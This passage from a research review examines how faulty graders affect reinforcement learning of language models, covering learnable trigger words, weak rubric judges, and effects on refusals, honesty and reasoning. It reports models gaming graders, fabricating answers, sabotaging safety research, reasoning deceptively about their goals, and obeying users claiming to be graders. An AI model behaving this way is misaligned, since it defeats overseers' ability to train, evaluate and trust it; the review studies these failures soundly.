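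A wrong answer key does more damage than random reversals at the same rate, because it rewards the same mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 with 100%. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) disputes a more optimistic finding, that training on entirely incorrect answers causes a loss of only about 5%. Such experiments can easily understate the harm if some of the supposedly wrong keys are right, as Zhu and Kang found for 16.4% of theirs.

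### Why wrong approvals can cost more than wrong rejections

Two of the graders in Rad and colleagues' experiment had a J of 0.3, but the one that rejected correct programs produced nearly twice as much improvement as the one that approved incorrect ones. This happened because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which was very different for the two graders.

At the start, 12.8% of the model's programs were right. The rejecting grader passed 30% of the right programs and none of the wrong ones, or about 4% of all programs. Its grades had a standard deviation of 0.19, so the gap in average advantage between right and wrong programs (J divided by the standard deviation) was 1.56. The approving grader passed every right program and 70% of the wrong ones, or about 74% of all programs. Its grades had a standard deviation of 0.44, so the gap was 0.68. The rejecting grader gave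 the model clear guidance because its passes were rare and went only to right programs. Right programs hardly stood out under the approving grader because most wrong ones passed too.

These figures assume large groups. With the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used, the gaps are closer to 0.75 and 0.60, because the rejecting grader fails all eight programs in almost three quarters of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

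The comparison reverses as the model improves. At 87.2% accuracy, the two gaps swap exactly, because the rejecting grader's verdicts are now the more widely spread. Rad and colleagues' formulas for late training also show this reversal. The share of bad answers falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time if the grader never rejects a good answer, but only in inverse proportion to training time if it sometimes does. They cite this as support for their experimental result, although the formulas suggest the opposite.

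Egashira and colleagues found some evidence of a reversal. Their OLMo3-7B model rose from about 16% to 93.5% on arithmetic with an accurate grader, so it spent much of its training above the halfway mark. It reached 87.4% when the grader approved half of its wrong answers at random, and 80.0% when the grader rejected half of its right ones. A Qwen model showed a small difference in the opposite direction, reaching 82.2% with wrong approvals and 84.1% with wrong rejections. These results suggest that random wrong approvals don't always do more harm than random wrong rejections, and that wrong approvals are more dangerous mainly when the model can learn to produce them.

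### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums of three to six decimal numbers. In each run, the grader passed every right answer and one kind of wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums. In the middle column, a sum counts as solved if any of 16 attempts was right.

| What the grader wrongly approved | Qwen3-1.7B, one try | Qwen3-1.7B, 16 tries | OLMo3-7B, one try |
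|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 86.2% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| Answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 87.4% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 90.0% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

The grader treated the two words identically, but rewarding "Certainly" stopped progress early, while rewarding "python" destroyed the skill. The difference came from what the models wrote along with each word. They put "Certainly" at the start of an answer and then worked through the sum as usual, so learning stopped once every answer passed. When they used "python," they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, so training reinforced the made-up results along with the word.

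Given 16 tries, the "Certainly" model solved nearly as many sums as the properly trained one, so it had the ability but used it less reliably. Some of its improvement may not have been in arithmetic, since the untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% when it sampled its answers less randomly. The "python" model failed even with 16 tries.

To find out what separates the two outcomes, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 further models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They explain the results by how often the phrase appeared before training and by what they call its conditional advantage:

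$$C(t) = \text{average of } A^*(y) \text{ over all answers } y \text{ that contain } t$$

Here t is the phrase, and A* is the advantage a perfect grader would give the answer. A positive value means that answers with the phrase are right more often than the others. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
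| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The grader approves right answers and also answers that contain a particular phrase. If the phrase mostly appears in right answers, it spreads with them, and progress stalls once nearly every answer contains it. If the phrase is common and mostly appears in wrong answers, it can take over, and accuracy collapses. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions. A rare phrase that mostly appears in wrong answers tends to die out, probably because right answers are sufficiently more common at the start.

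Gupta and Joshi summarize the rule as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. This product shows that both factors matter, but it doesn't rank phrases by the damage they do. It is about +0.033 for "to the result," which left the model at 68%, −0.017 for "reason step by," which left it at 2%, and −0.008 for "let me verify," which did no harm. In these examples, the sign has to be considered before the size, because a positive product means a stall, while a negative one is harmless or ruinous depending on its size.

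When the grader approved wrong "python" answers only half the time, the models never took up the habit and learned almost as well as with an accurate grader. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on which answers are truly right, not on how often the grader makes a mistake. The baseline explains the result better, because an answer that passes half the time beats the group average only while that average is below 50%. As right answers become more common, the average rises past 50% and training starts to discourage "python." If the grader approves 80% of such answers, this should happen later, when the average passes 80%. In that run, the Qwen model began to collapse, then recovered after about step 100.

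A low initial error rate offers little protection. In one test, Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer, either above or below. This halved the range of wrong answers it approved, but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. They suspect the one-sided rule trained the models to overestimate or underestimate.

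Models got around wrong rejections more easily. One grader rejected every answer in English, which at first meant rejecting almost everything, right or wrong. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic after a delay.

The main pattern held across three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but it depends on the model's behavior before training. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python," so the error had no effect on it.

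Models also find triggers in real judges without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 runs against one judging model collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In another experiment, 94% of outputs shrank to a stock opening phrase with no answer.

### Weak tests and weak judges

Most wrong approvals in practice are less blatant than those triggered by a magic word. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied wrong approvals from the tests in MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. MBPP+, a later project, added about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 tasks with either the original or the additional tests, in five runs of 400 steps each, and registered the main predictions and analyses in advance.

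The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on held-out tasks, the models trained on strong tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points. The strong tests also scored the held-out tasks, which should have favored the models trained on those tests. Two other small models gave similar results.

Zhang audited all 2,821 wrong approvals in the Qwen runs and found that 47.6% had gone to programs with real bugs. But such approvals didn't become more frequent during training, even when it was extended to twice as many steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same faulty programs. The weak tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the model was already making, without teaching it to make more.

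Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. A judging model checked each answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, and the reward was the weighted share of points it credited. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak, cheap judge, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies, which played no part in training, graded the answers again.

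Under the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores leveled off. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the judge's newly credited points that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

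The share of wrong credits could grow even if the model wasn't learning to fool the judge, because genuine improvements get harder to find as training goes on. But under the weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end.

The most likely reason the two studies disagree is that their exploits differ in how well they carry over from one prompt to the next. A hole in an MBPP test suite lets through particular wrong programs for one task, and writing such a program doesn't help with the next task. In the largest category of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. The weak judge's mistakes were more general. It credited answers that met only part of a requirement, implied something without stating it, or merely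 touched on the right topic. A model can do these things on any question, so each wrong credit reinforces a habit that leads to more wrong credits.

The form of the reward probably mattered too. A program either passed the tests or failed, so a correct program already earned full marks. But a rubric has many points, so an answer can nearly always earn another by covering more material, even if it covers it poorly.

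The studies also differ in model size, subject and number of training prompts, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Size alone probably doesn't explain the rubric result, because Mahmoud and colleagues saw wrong credits rise by similar amounts in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. But Zhang's models were all smaller than these, and Zhang doesn't extend the conclusion beyond them.

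### Graders that become more lenient during training

A grader can also become more lenient when the answers it grades change, even if the grader itself stays the same. Suppose it catches every mistake of one kind and none of another, and the model's mistakes are split evenly between the two. At first, it catches half of them. Training then removes the kind it catches, so eventually it catches almost none of the mistakes that remain.

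Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi report measurements by Zhou and colleagues of a grader that judges answers without a reference solution. As the answering model became stronger, the share of wrong answers the grader caught fell from 68% to 17%. If the grader approved 95% of right answers throughout, its J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. It also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter, so it was least reliable on the problems a strong model could still learn from.

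Those figures come from different answering models, not stages of one training run, so Gupta and Joshi treat the idea that graders with a reference answer deteriorate in the same way as a hypothesis. There is clearer evidence from training runs that use the model's own majority vote as the answer key. In one, the accuracy of the reward fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

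### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies address one kind of error, and developers can't assume they work on another. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defenses against learnable wrong approvals during actual training, and each study covered just one task or a few models.

| Remedy | Error in the test | Result | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust updates for known error rates | Wrong rejections that depend on format | 31.2, against 20.4 without it | Needs error rates; fails on answer keys built from the model's own mistakes |
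| Have a small model recheck rejections | Natural wrong rejections | 2.6 to 2.8 points gained | 6% more time per step; may add wrong approvals |
| Retrain the judge on answers that fooled it | Learnable wrong approvals | Prevented all eight collapses seen without it | A new search found more such answers |
| Repair the 18 worst test suites | Natural wrong approvals | Removed about half of the wrongly given reward | Needs an audit; covers only what it finds |
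| Alternate with a trusted grader | Planted triggers | Turned stalls into delays; prevented collapse if used often | Trusted grading on 10% to 50% of steps; the trigger remains |
| Use a stronger rubric judge | Errors of a weak judge | About a seventh as many wrong credits | More expensive; doesn't fix a poor rubric |
| Add a small reward for reasoning phrases | Low scores from a weak reward model | Cut the deficit against the best reward model from 25% to 8% | Led to overlong answers when used alone |

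Developers can start repairing test suites before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and looked for ones that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. The results predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the strong tests barely improved the final model, so the main benefit at this scale was a more accurate training score.

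Alternating graders works best with triggers like "Certainly." Once every answer contains the word, only the trusted grader's steps affect the model, so Egashira and colleagues needed that grader just once every ten steps. With the trigger "python," the faulty grader trains the model toward bad answers before every answer gets approved. The trusted grader prevented a collapse when it ran every second step, but not when it ran every tenth.

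Using a more accurate grader often helps less than its accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite an answer checker that was far more accurate than a standard one but raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. A better judge also can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. Gupta and Joshi report that even after training with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' model lost to its untrained version on 78.4% of prompts when judges compared the answers without a rubric. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points, but its answers were less accurate and less concise.

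If a developer can afford only a weak judge, stopping training early limits the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't require expensive judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's requirements. In all four main runs, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's scores did. The weak judge's scores couldn't be used as a warning sign, since they were highest at or near the end of training.

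## Effects on safety, honesty and readable reasoning

Graders for mathematics and code check whether an answer is right, not whether the model would refuse to help with a crime, admit that it can't answer a question, or write reasoning that a person can follow. Developers train models to do these things too, but much of a model's training uses rewards that don't depend on them, and a faulty grader may even reward the opposite.

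### Why values might persist, erode or spread

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the main argument for expecting a model's values to persist. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever processes inside the model led to the rewarded behavior, rather than becoming something the model wants. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward, and argues that policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, won't generally produce such agents. If so, a model won't become dishonest just because honesty is no longer rewarded, since training doesn't consistently strengthen or weaken a habit that has no effect on the reward.

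The writer Gwern disagrees. The forum question *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target* recounts his reply that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The dispute matters once approval becomes universal. A reward optimizer that had behaved well only to win approval would no longer have a reason to do so. Its behavior could change without further training as soon as it noticed that approval was guaranteed, whereas values of the kind Turner describes would persist.

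A model's values may also erode as a side effect of training on something else. The same parameters produce all of a model's behavior, so an update that improves its coding can also weaken its refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that training safe chat models on harmless examples could make them less likely to refuse dangerous requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar effect in reasoning models. After harmless reasoning training, they can produce reasoning that justifies complying with requests they would otherwise refuse.

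The model might also generalize from what the grader approved. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a common explanation, in which a model trained on one kind of misbehavior adopts a harmful persona that then shapes what it does elsewhere. On this account, the direction of the change depends on what the approved behavior implies about the character of someone who would behave that way.

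### Preferences that the reward ignored

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came close to testing these predictions directly. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution. Besides rules on honesty and harm, the constitution included two preferences that the original model lacked, one for six listed cheeses and one for America. Such arbitrary preferences make good markers because there is no obvious reason why later training would affect them.

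Two of the resulting models then trained for 50 steps on fixing bugs in ordinary software, with the tests protected against tampering. Before this training, both almost always chose an American company over a foreign one. Afterwards, they did so 59.5% and 77.0% of the time, although the reward had nothing to do with countries. In a separate control that replaced some harmful requests with harmless chat requests, the American preference ended between 18.8% and 89.0%, while the cheese preference stayed above 90%.

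The cheese preference may have been stronger. In a related model, it had reached 97.8% after the imitation stage of character training, compared with 69.2% for the American preference. That would fit the idea that the most weakly learned dispositions fade first, but Khursheed and colleagues didn't test it.

The bug-fixing runs also increased lying. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe, the rate rose from 18.6% to 25.2% in one model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other. Both models already lied at about the original model's rate before these runs, so the increase can't be a partial return to the original behavior, as the fading American preference could be. Each model had only one bug-fixing run, so some of the increase may be chance.

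Harmful actions in simulated office work, such as leaking documents or blackmail, became no more common after bug fixing. Severe misalignment on general questions stayed at or below 0.5% after every kind of training in the study. At least one preference faded with no reward opposing it, which counts against the simplest form of the persistence argument, but the results don't show a general collapse of values.

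### Refusals after training on mathematics and code

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared how often models gave harmful answers before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. The rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning, but rose by 24.8 points in models trained to imitate worked solutions. They conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable answers preserves safety.

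The average hides a difference between models. These are the rates of harmful answers on BeaverTails, the largest of the five tests, with 1,000 prompts:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, math (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, math (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, math | 26.1% | 28.2% |
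| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, math | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, math | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The improvement comes entirely from the mathematics model, which already answered most harmful prompts and so had few refusals to lose. The other four reinforcement learning runs all show increases, averaging 2.8 points. The largest, in the 32-billion-parameter model, is too big to be sampling noise in the test, although that model's scores on the four smaller tests barely changed. Reinforcement learning therefore did far less damage than imitation, but the claim that it did none is too strong for the models with the most safety training.

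Cho and colleagues also explain when safety should survive. They treat each answer as following one of several paths, with a success rate g and a safety rate s. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each path by w = exp(g/β), apart from a common rescaling, where β is the strength of the penalty. Average safety then changes by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\text{E}[w]}$$

with the covariance and the mean taken over the starting model's answers. If successful paths are neither safer nor less safe than others, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

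The covariance is also zero when approval is uninformative, because a grader who approves everything or tosses a coin gives every path the same g. When a user rewards flattery, g measures flattery, so safety falls if the more flattering paths are less safe.

But the formula describes the end point of ideal training, without drift or clipping, and it is extremely sensitive to small correlations. With β at 0.001, the value for the 32-billion-parameter run, the formula multiplies a path's weight relative to another's by about 22,000 if it succeeds one percentage point more often. Real training stops long before that point, but even when success is nearly independent of the path, training may still change which paths the model favors.

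Standard safety tests can also miss a decline in safety. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained to search the web mostly still refused harmful requests, but under some conditions became less safe than they were before training.

### Admitting that a question has no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested models on math problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the models' refusal rate by more than 80%, and the models confidently made up answers instead.

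The reward probably caused the models' reduced willingness to decline directly, although the change looks like erosion. If every training problem has an answer, a guess sometimes earns a point and declining never does, so training teaches the model to guess, even though nobody designed the reward to measure candor. When Shi and colleagues made unanswerable problems 10% of the training data, the models largely recovered their willingness to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

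Universal approval would remove the pressure to guess, because declining to answer would be rewarded just as much. But a model that had already learned to bluff from an accurate grader would go on bluffing, because nothing in training would correct it.

### How much a model forgets

Abilities that the reward doesn't measure can also suffer. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. Imitation training lowered its scores on those benchmarks substantially as it improved at the new task. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill by a similar amount and left the other scores nearly unchanged, even without a KL penalty.

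The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answer probabilities on the new task had moved from their starting point, measured by KL divergence (the quantity that a KL penalty limits). It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the size of the change in the parameters predicted forgetting much less well. That fits Mao and colleagues' runs on nonsense prompts, which changed a model's parameters but hardly affected its arithmetic.

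Reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does because it trains on the model's own answers, so it mostly reweights answers the model might have written anyway. To check this, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a method that rewards correct answers and ignores wrong ones. It preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. They also gave the small network imitation targets chosen to keep it as close as possible to its starting point, and the network forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning.

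They prove that, under certain conditions, training on a pass-or-fail reward leads to the always-passing policy closest to the model's starting policy. If a grader approves everything, that is the starting policy itself. If a coin flip determines approval, the theorem doesn't apply, because no answer reliably passes.

Gupta and Joshi report a result from Cai and colleagues in which Llama-3.2-3B was trained on mathematics with uncorrected grading errors. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, dropped from 73.9% to 43.9%. This doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*, which used accurate rewards. Noisy rewards may move a model further from its starting point for each point of skill gained, or Llama may be more fragile than Qwen. Measuring KL divergence in both settings would help to distinguish these explanations. The 30-point drop may also overstate how much science the model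 forgot, since models can lose marks by changing how they present an answer.

### Reasoning that nobody grades

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Often the grader scores only the answer, but the training update applies to every word, so the wording of the reasoning is reinforced or discouraged depending on the answer that follows it. The gibberish that a small model produced after training on a single problem is an extreme case of this.

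Large models show milder versions of this unreadable reasoning. The essay *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* and the long debate beneath it contain many examples. OpenAI's o3 produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in its reasoning as in ordinary web text. In GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of the reasoning was in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5.

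One explanation is drift, in which odd usages accumulate by chance because nothing in an answer-only reward favors ordinary English. A researcher who studied o3's transcripts argues in the discussion that the meanings of words shifted during its training on difficult tasks, before any safety training. But the researcher attributes the endless repetition almost entirely to the later safety training, some of which acted directly on the reasoning text. Answer-only rewards therefore don't fully explain the strangest passages.

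The odd words might instead be useful to the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning often made sense in context. But they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into loops, which would be surprising if they were part of a more efficient private language.

A third possible explanation is pressure to be brief, which the essay tests on DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalized long reasoning. As the model works through a puzzle, it drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates names. But the abbreviations often save no tokens. "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes one, and writing out the words in a 92-token passage of this shorthand reduced it to 89 tokens. Some of the stray Chinese in such reasoning also contains mistakes that people typically make when typing on a keyboard. The essay concludes that the model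 imitates hurried human notes, which seems right for these examples. A length penalty could still be why the model adopts that style.

For o3, drift seems a more convincing explanation than usefulness or brevity, but the evidence is limited. Several other companies' models reason in fairly plain English after extensive reinforcement learning. Their developers may have trained the reasoning to be readable, or the models may have started from cleaner examples. Outsiders usually can't tell which.

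Readable reasoning can also be misleading. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's written steps affect its answer, and whether a checker could reach the answer from those steps alone. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models, rewarding correct answers did not guarantee that the steps affected the answer or that a checker could reach it from them.

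The content of the reasoning can also change. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that o3 and newer OpenAI models reasoned more about how a task was graded or supervised as training on difficult tasks went on. *A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning about Reward*, which discusses a related experiment, quotes their observation that this also happened in models that had already been through safety training. A model that thinks about its grader doesn't necessarily care only about reward, but it is more likely to notice when its grade no longer depends on its behavior.

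### When approved cheating spreads

A model whose bad behavior is wrongly approved can learn more than that behavior. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where the graders accepted such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests.

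In one test, the model was asked to work on code for safety research and tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in half of its responses, planning to appear better behaved than it was. It also cooperated with malicious characters in test scenarios. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made it behave well in chat, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

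When a line in the training prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The grader approved the same behavior in both cases, so the spread from cheating to other misconduct must have depended on what the cheating meant in context. Cheating against instructions fits a dishonest character in a way that permitted cheating doesn't.

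Permission seems to work less well when the model only reads about it beforehand. Training a model on documents that described cheating as acceptable did not prevent wider misalignment once the model learned to cheat, according to Khursheed and colleagues' summary of Jose and Stastny (2026) in *Shallow Beliefs*.

Rewarding cheating doesn't always have such broad effects. When Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that allowed cheating, the model's cheating rate on one set of new tasks rose from 3% to 38%, but severe misalignment stayed near zero. Their result could differ from Anthropic's because they trained for only 50 steps, or because gpt-oss-20b had already been through OpenAI's safety training, whereas Anthropic started from a pretrained model.

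Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of wrong approval. It rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written in a certain style and penalized it for answering plainly written ones. This training made harmful actions more common in the simulated office tests. In control runs that replaced the styled harmful requests with harmless ones, the rate ended 6 to 11 points lower. Rewarding harmful answers therefore caused some misconduct of a different kind in the office tests.

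Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models wrote that the rule didn't apply, in one case because the weapon was "just a small weapon." This suggests the training hadn't simply erased their rules. After the same training, the original model wrote such arguments before only 34% of its harmful answers. Reminding the constitution-trained models of their rules reduced the damage only slightly.

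In one variation, the signal for giving harmful answers was the user claiming to be one of the model's graders. By the end of training, the model answered 96% of harmful requests that came with this claim and under 1% of those that didn't. Midway through, it had also been answering up to a third of harmful requests without the claim. Only continued disapproval limited the harmful answers to users who made the claim. If the grader had started approving everything midway through, nothing would have corrected the harmful answers to other users.

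Good behavior learned in one area can also carry over to others. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with training on health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than one that got only the usual training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points, and 14 of the improvements were statistically significant. The comparison can't show whether the usual training had eroded these traits, because both models received it.

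How far a lesson generalizes may depend on how unified the model's character is. Across a range of OpenAI models, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.11 between scores on different alignment tests. A single common factor explained just 28% of the variation, though that was more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. If one persona governed everything a model does, the scores would probably be more strongly correlated.

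When every answer is approved, GRPO favors no behavior over another, so it shouldn't spread misconduct in this way. Training a model to imitate every approved answer, including the bad ones, could still spread it.

### A direct test

These studies of refusals, honesty and misconduct used rewards that favored some answers over others. Shao and colleagues used random rewards, as did Mao and colleagues, but both groups were studying mathematics. Any claim about how constant or random approval affects a model's values is therefore an inference from related studies.

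A direct test would train copies of a safety-trained chat model on the same everyday prompts with different rewards: constant approval, approval decided by coin toss, scores from an accurate grader, and approval from a user who likes only flattery. Another group would get constant approval without a baseline. At regular intervals, fixed tests not used in training would measure refusals, lying, willingness to admit ignorance, and harmful actions when the model acts as an agent. Implanting an arbitrary preference, like the one for cheese, would help detect erosion that could not be due to any reward.

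If a model's values persist unless training favors different ones, constant approval with a baseline should change nothing, and approval decided by coin toss should make individual runs differ without shifting their average. A consistent decline in either group would suggest that the values erode on their own. If the model generalizes from what the user approves, the flattery group should change most, including on tests unrelated to flattery.

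One run per condition wouldn't be enough, since chance alone can make a single model more or less honest. If chance typically moved a run's lying rate by 5 points, 16 runs would estimate the average to within about 2.5 points. The researchers would also need to report every run, because a developer releases one model, which may differ from the average. Some copies should begin with an accurate grader and switch to constant approval partway through, which is closer to what happens when a model becomes too capable for its tests or its users stop complaining.

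## Experiments with agreeable users

In most of the experiments so far, a program or a second model decided which answers to approve. People tend to approve answers more readily than programs do, and they often can't tell whether a job was done properly.

### Trainers who praise bad play

Researchers noticed this kindness years before chatbots, when volunteers trained simple agents by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked at 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more praise than criticism, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the 27 Tetris trainers did so even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game and in many cases averaged less than one. (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding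 Human Feedback (UWU)*, give the share as 17%, which matches eight of all 46 trainers.)

In Thomaz (2006), people teaching a robot also gave it more praise than criticism. They may have believed that praise motivates a learner, or felt that the robot ignored their criticism.

In a pilot study by Eggers and colleagues, 14 people rated recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half the recordings showed failures, but participants gave on average 1.7 times as much praise as criticism. When the robot's screen showed a cuter face, the ratio rose to 2.65, though with so few people the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061).

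### How praise can teach an agent to go in circles

Suppose a robot stands three squares from its goal. The trainer gives +1 for each step toward the goal and −0.5 for each step away, and the session ends when the robot arrives. Walking straight there earns 3 points. Stepping forward and back earns half a point per round trip, so seven round trips earn 3.5. If the robot learns to maximize total reward, it will keep making round trips and never finish. A bonus for arriving doesn't help, because enough round trips will earn more than any bonus. If the trainer criticized as strongly as they praised, each round trip would earn nothing and the robot would walk to the goal.

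Agents usually multiply the value of a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, pacing back and forth from the start is worth about 2.9 points and walking straight to the goal about 2.7. With a factor of 0.7, pacing is worth 1.3 and walking 2.2, so the robot walks to the goal.

Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. They had 42 people train an agent to cross a grid of 30 squares, with discount factors from 0 to 1. The agents succeeded less often as the factor rose. In 35 of the 42 cases, a model of the trainer's feedback contained a loop with a positive total. This included half of the cases in which the trainer had mostly criticized. In the car task, agents that didn't discount future rewards performed as badly as possible with all 19 trainers' feedback, but collected more predicted praise than agents that maximized only the next reward.

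In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) partly fixed this problem by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal and letting it count the praise from later rounds. Reaching the goal no longer cut off future praise, and agents generally learned the task with any discount factor below 1. But generous praise caused problems again with learning methods that mostly update squares near the agent, as many common methods do.

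Most of the language-model training described so far scores each answer once, so a model can't earn more by repeating the behavior that was rewarded. A chatbot trained on its total approval over a conversation might earn more that way, because every extra pleasant exchange would add to the total.

### Praise as a comment on progress

Trainers probably mean their praise as a comment on the learner's current behavior, not as points to collect, as MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well for two rounds, but in the third it always took the same acceptable but roundabout route. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round received an average rating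 of +9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if acceptably and −10.8 if well.

On this view, feedback measures an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues built a training method, COACH, that uses the trainer's feedback directly as the advantage. As the learner adopts a good action, that action stops being better than usual, so praise for it should fade to zero. The pacing robot would then get no praise for stepping forward and would be criticized for stepping back, so pacing would no longer earn it net praise.

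COACH relies on trainers to let their praise fade. Constant praise would cause the same problem as training without a baseline.

Ratings that depend on the learner's current behavior are also hard to reuse. People with a bad dog praised the same step that people with a good dog criticized. A reward model trained on ratings from several stages of a model's development would mix the standards users applied at each stage, and might keep rewarding answers that users no longer consider an improvement.

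### Nightly lessons from simulated shoppers

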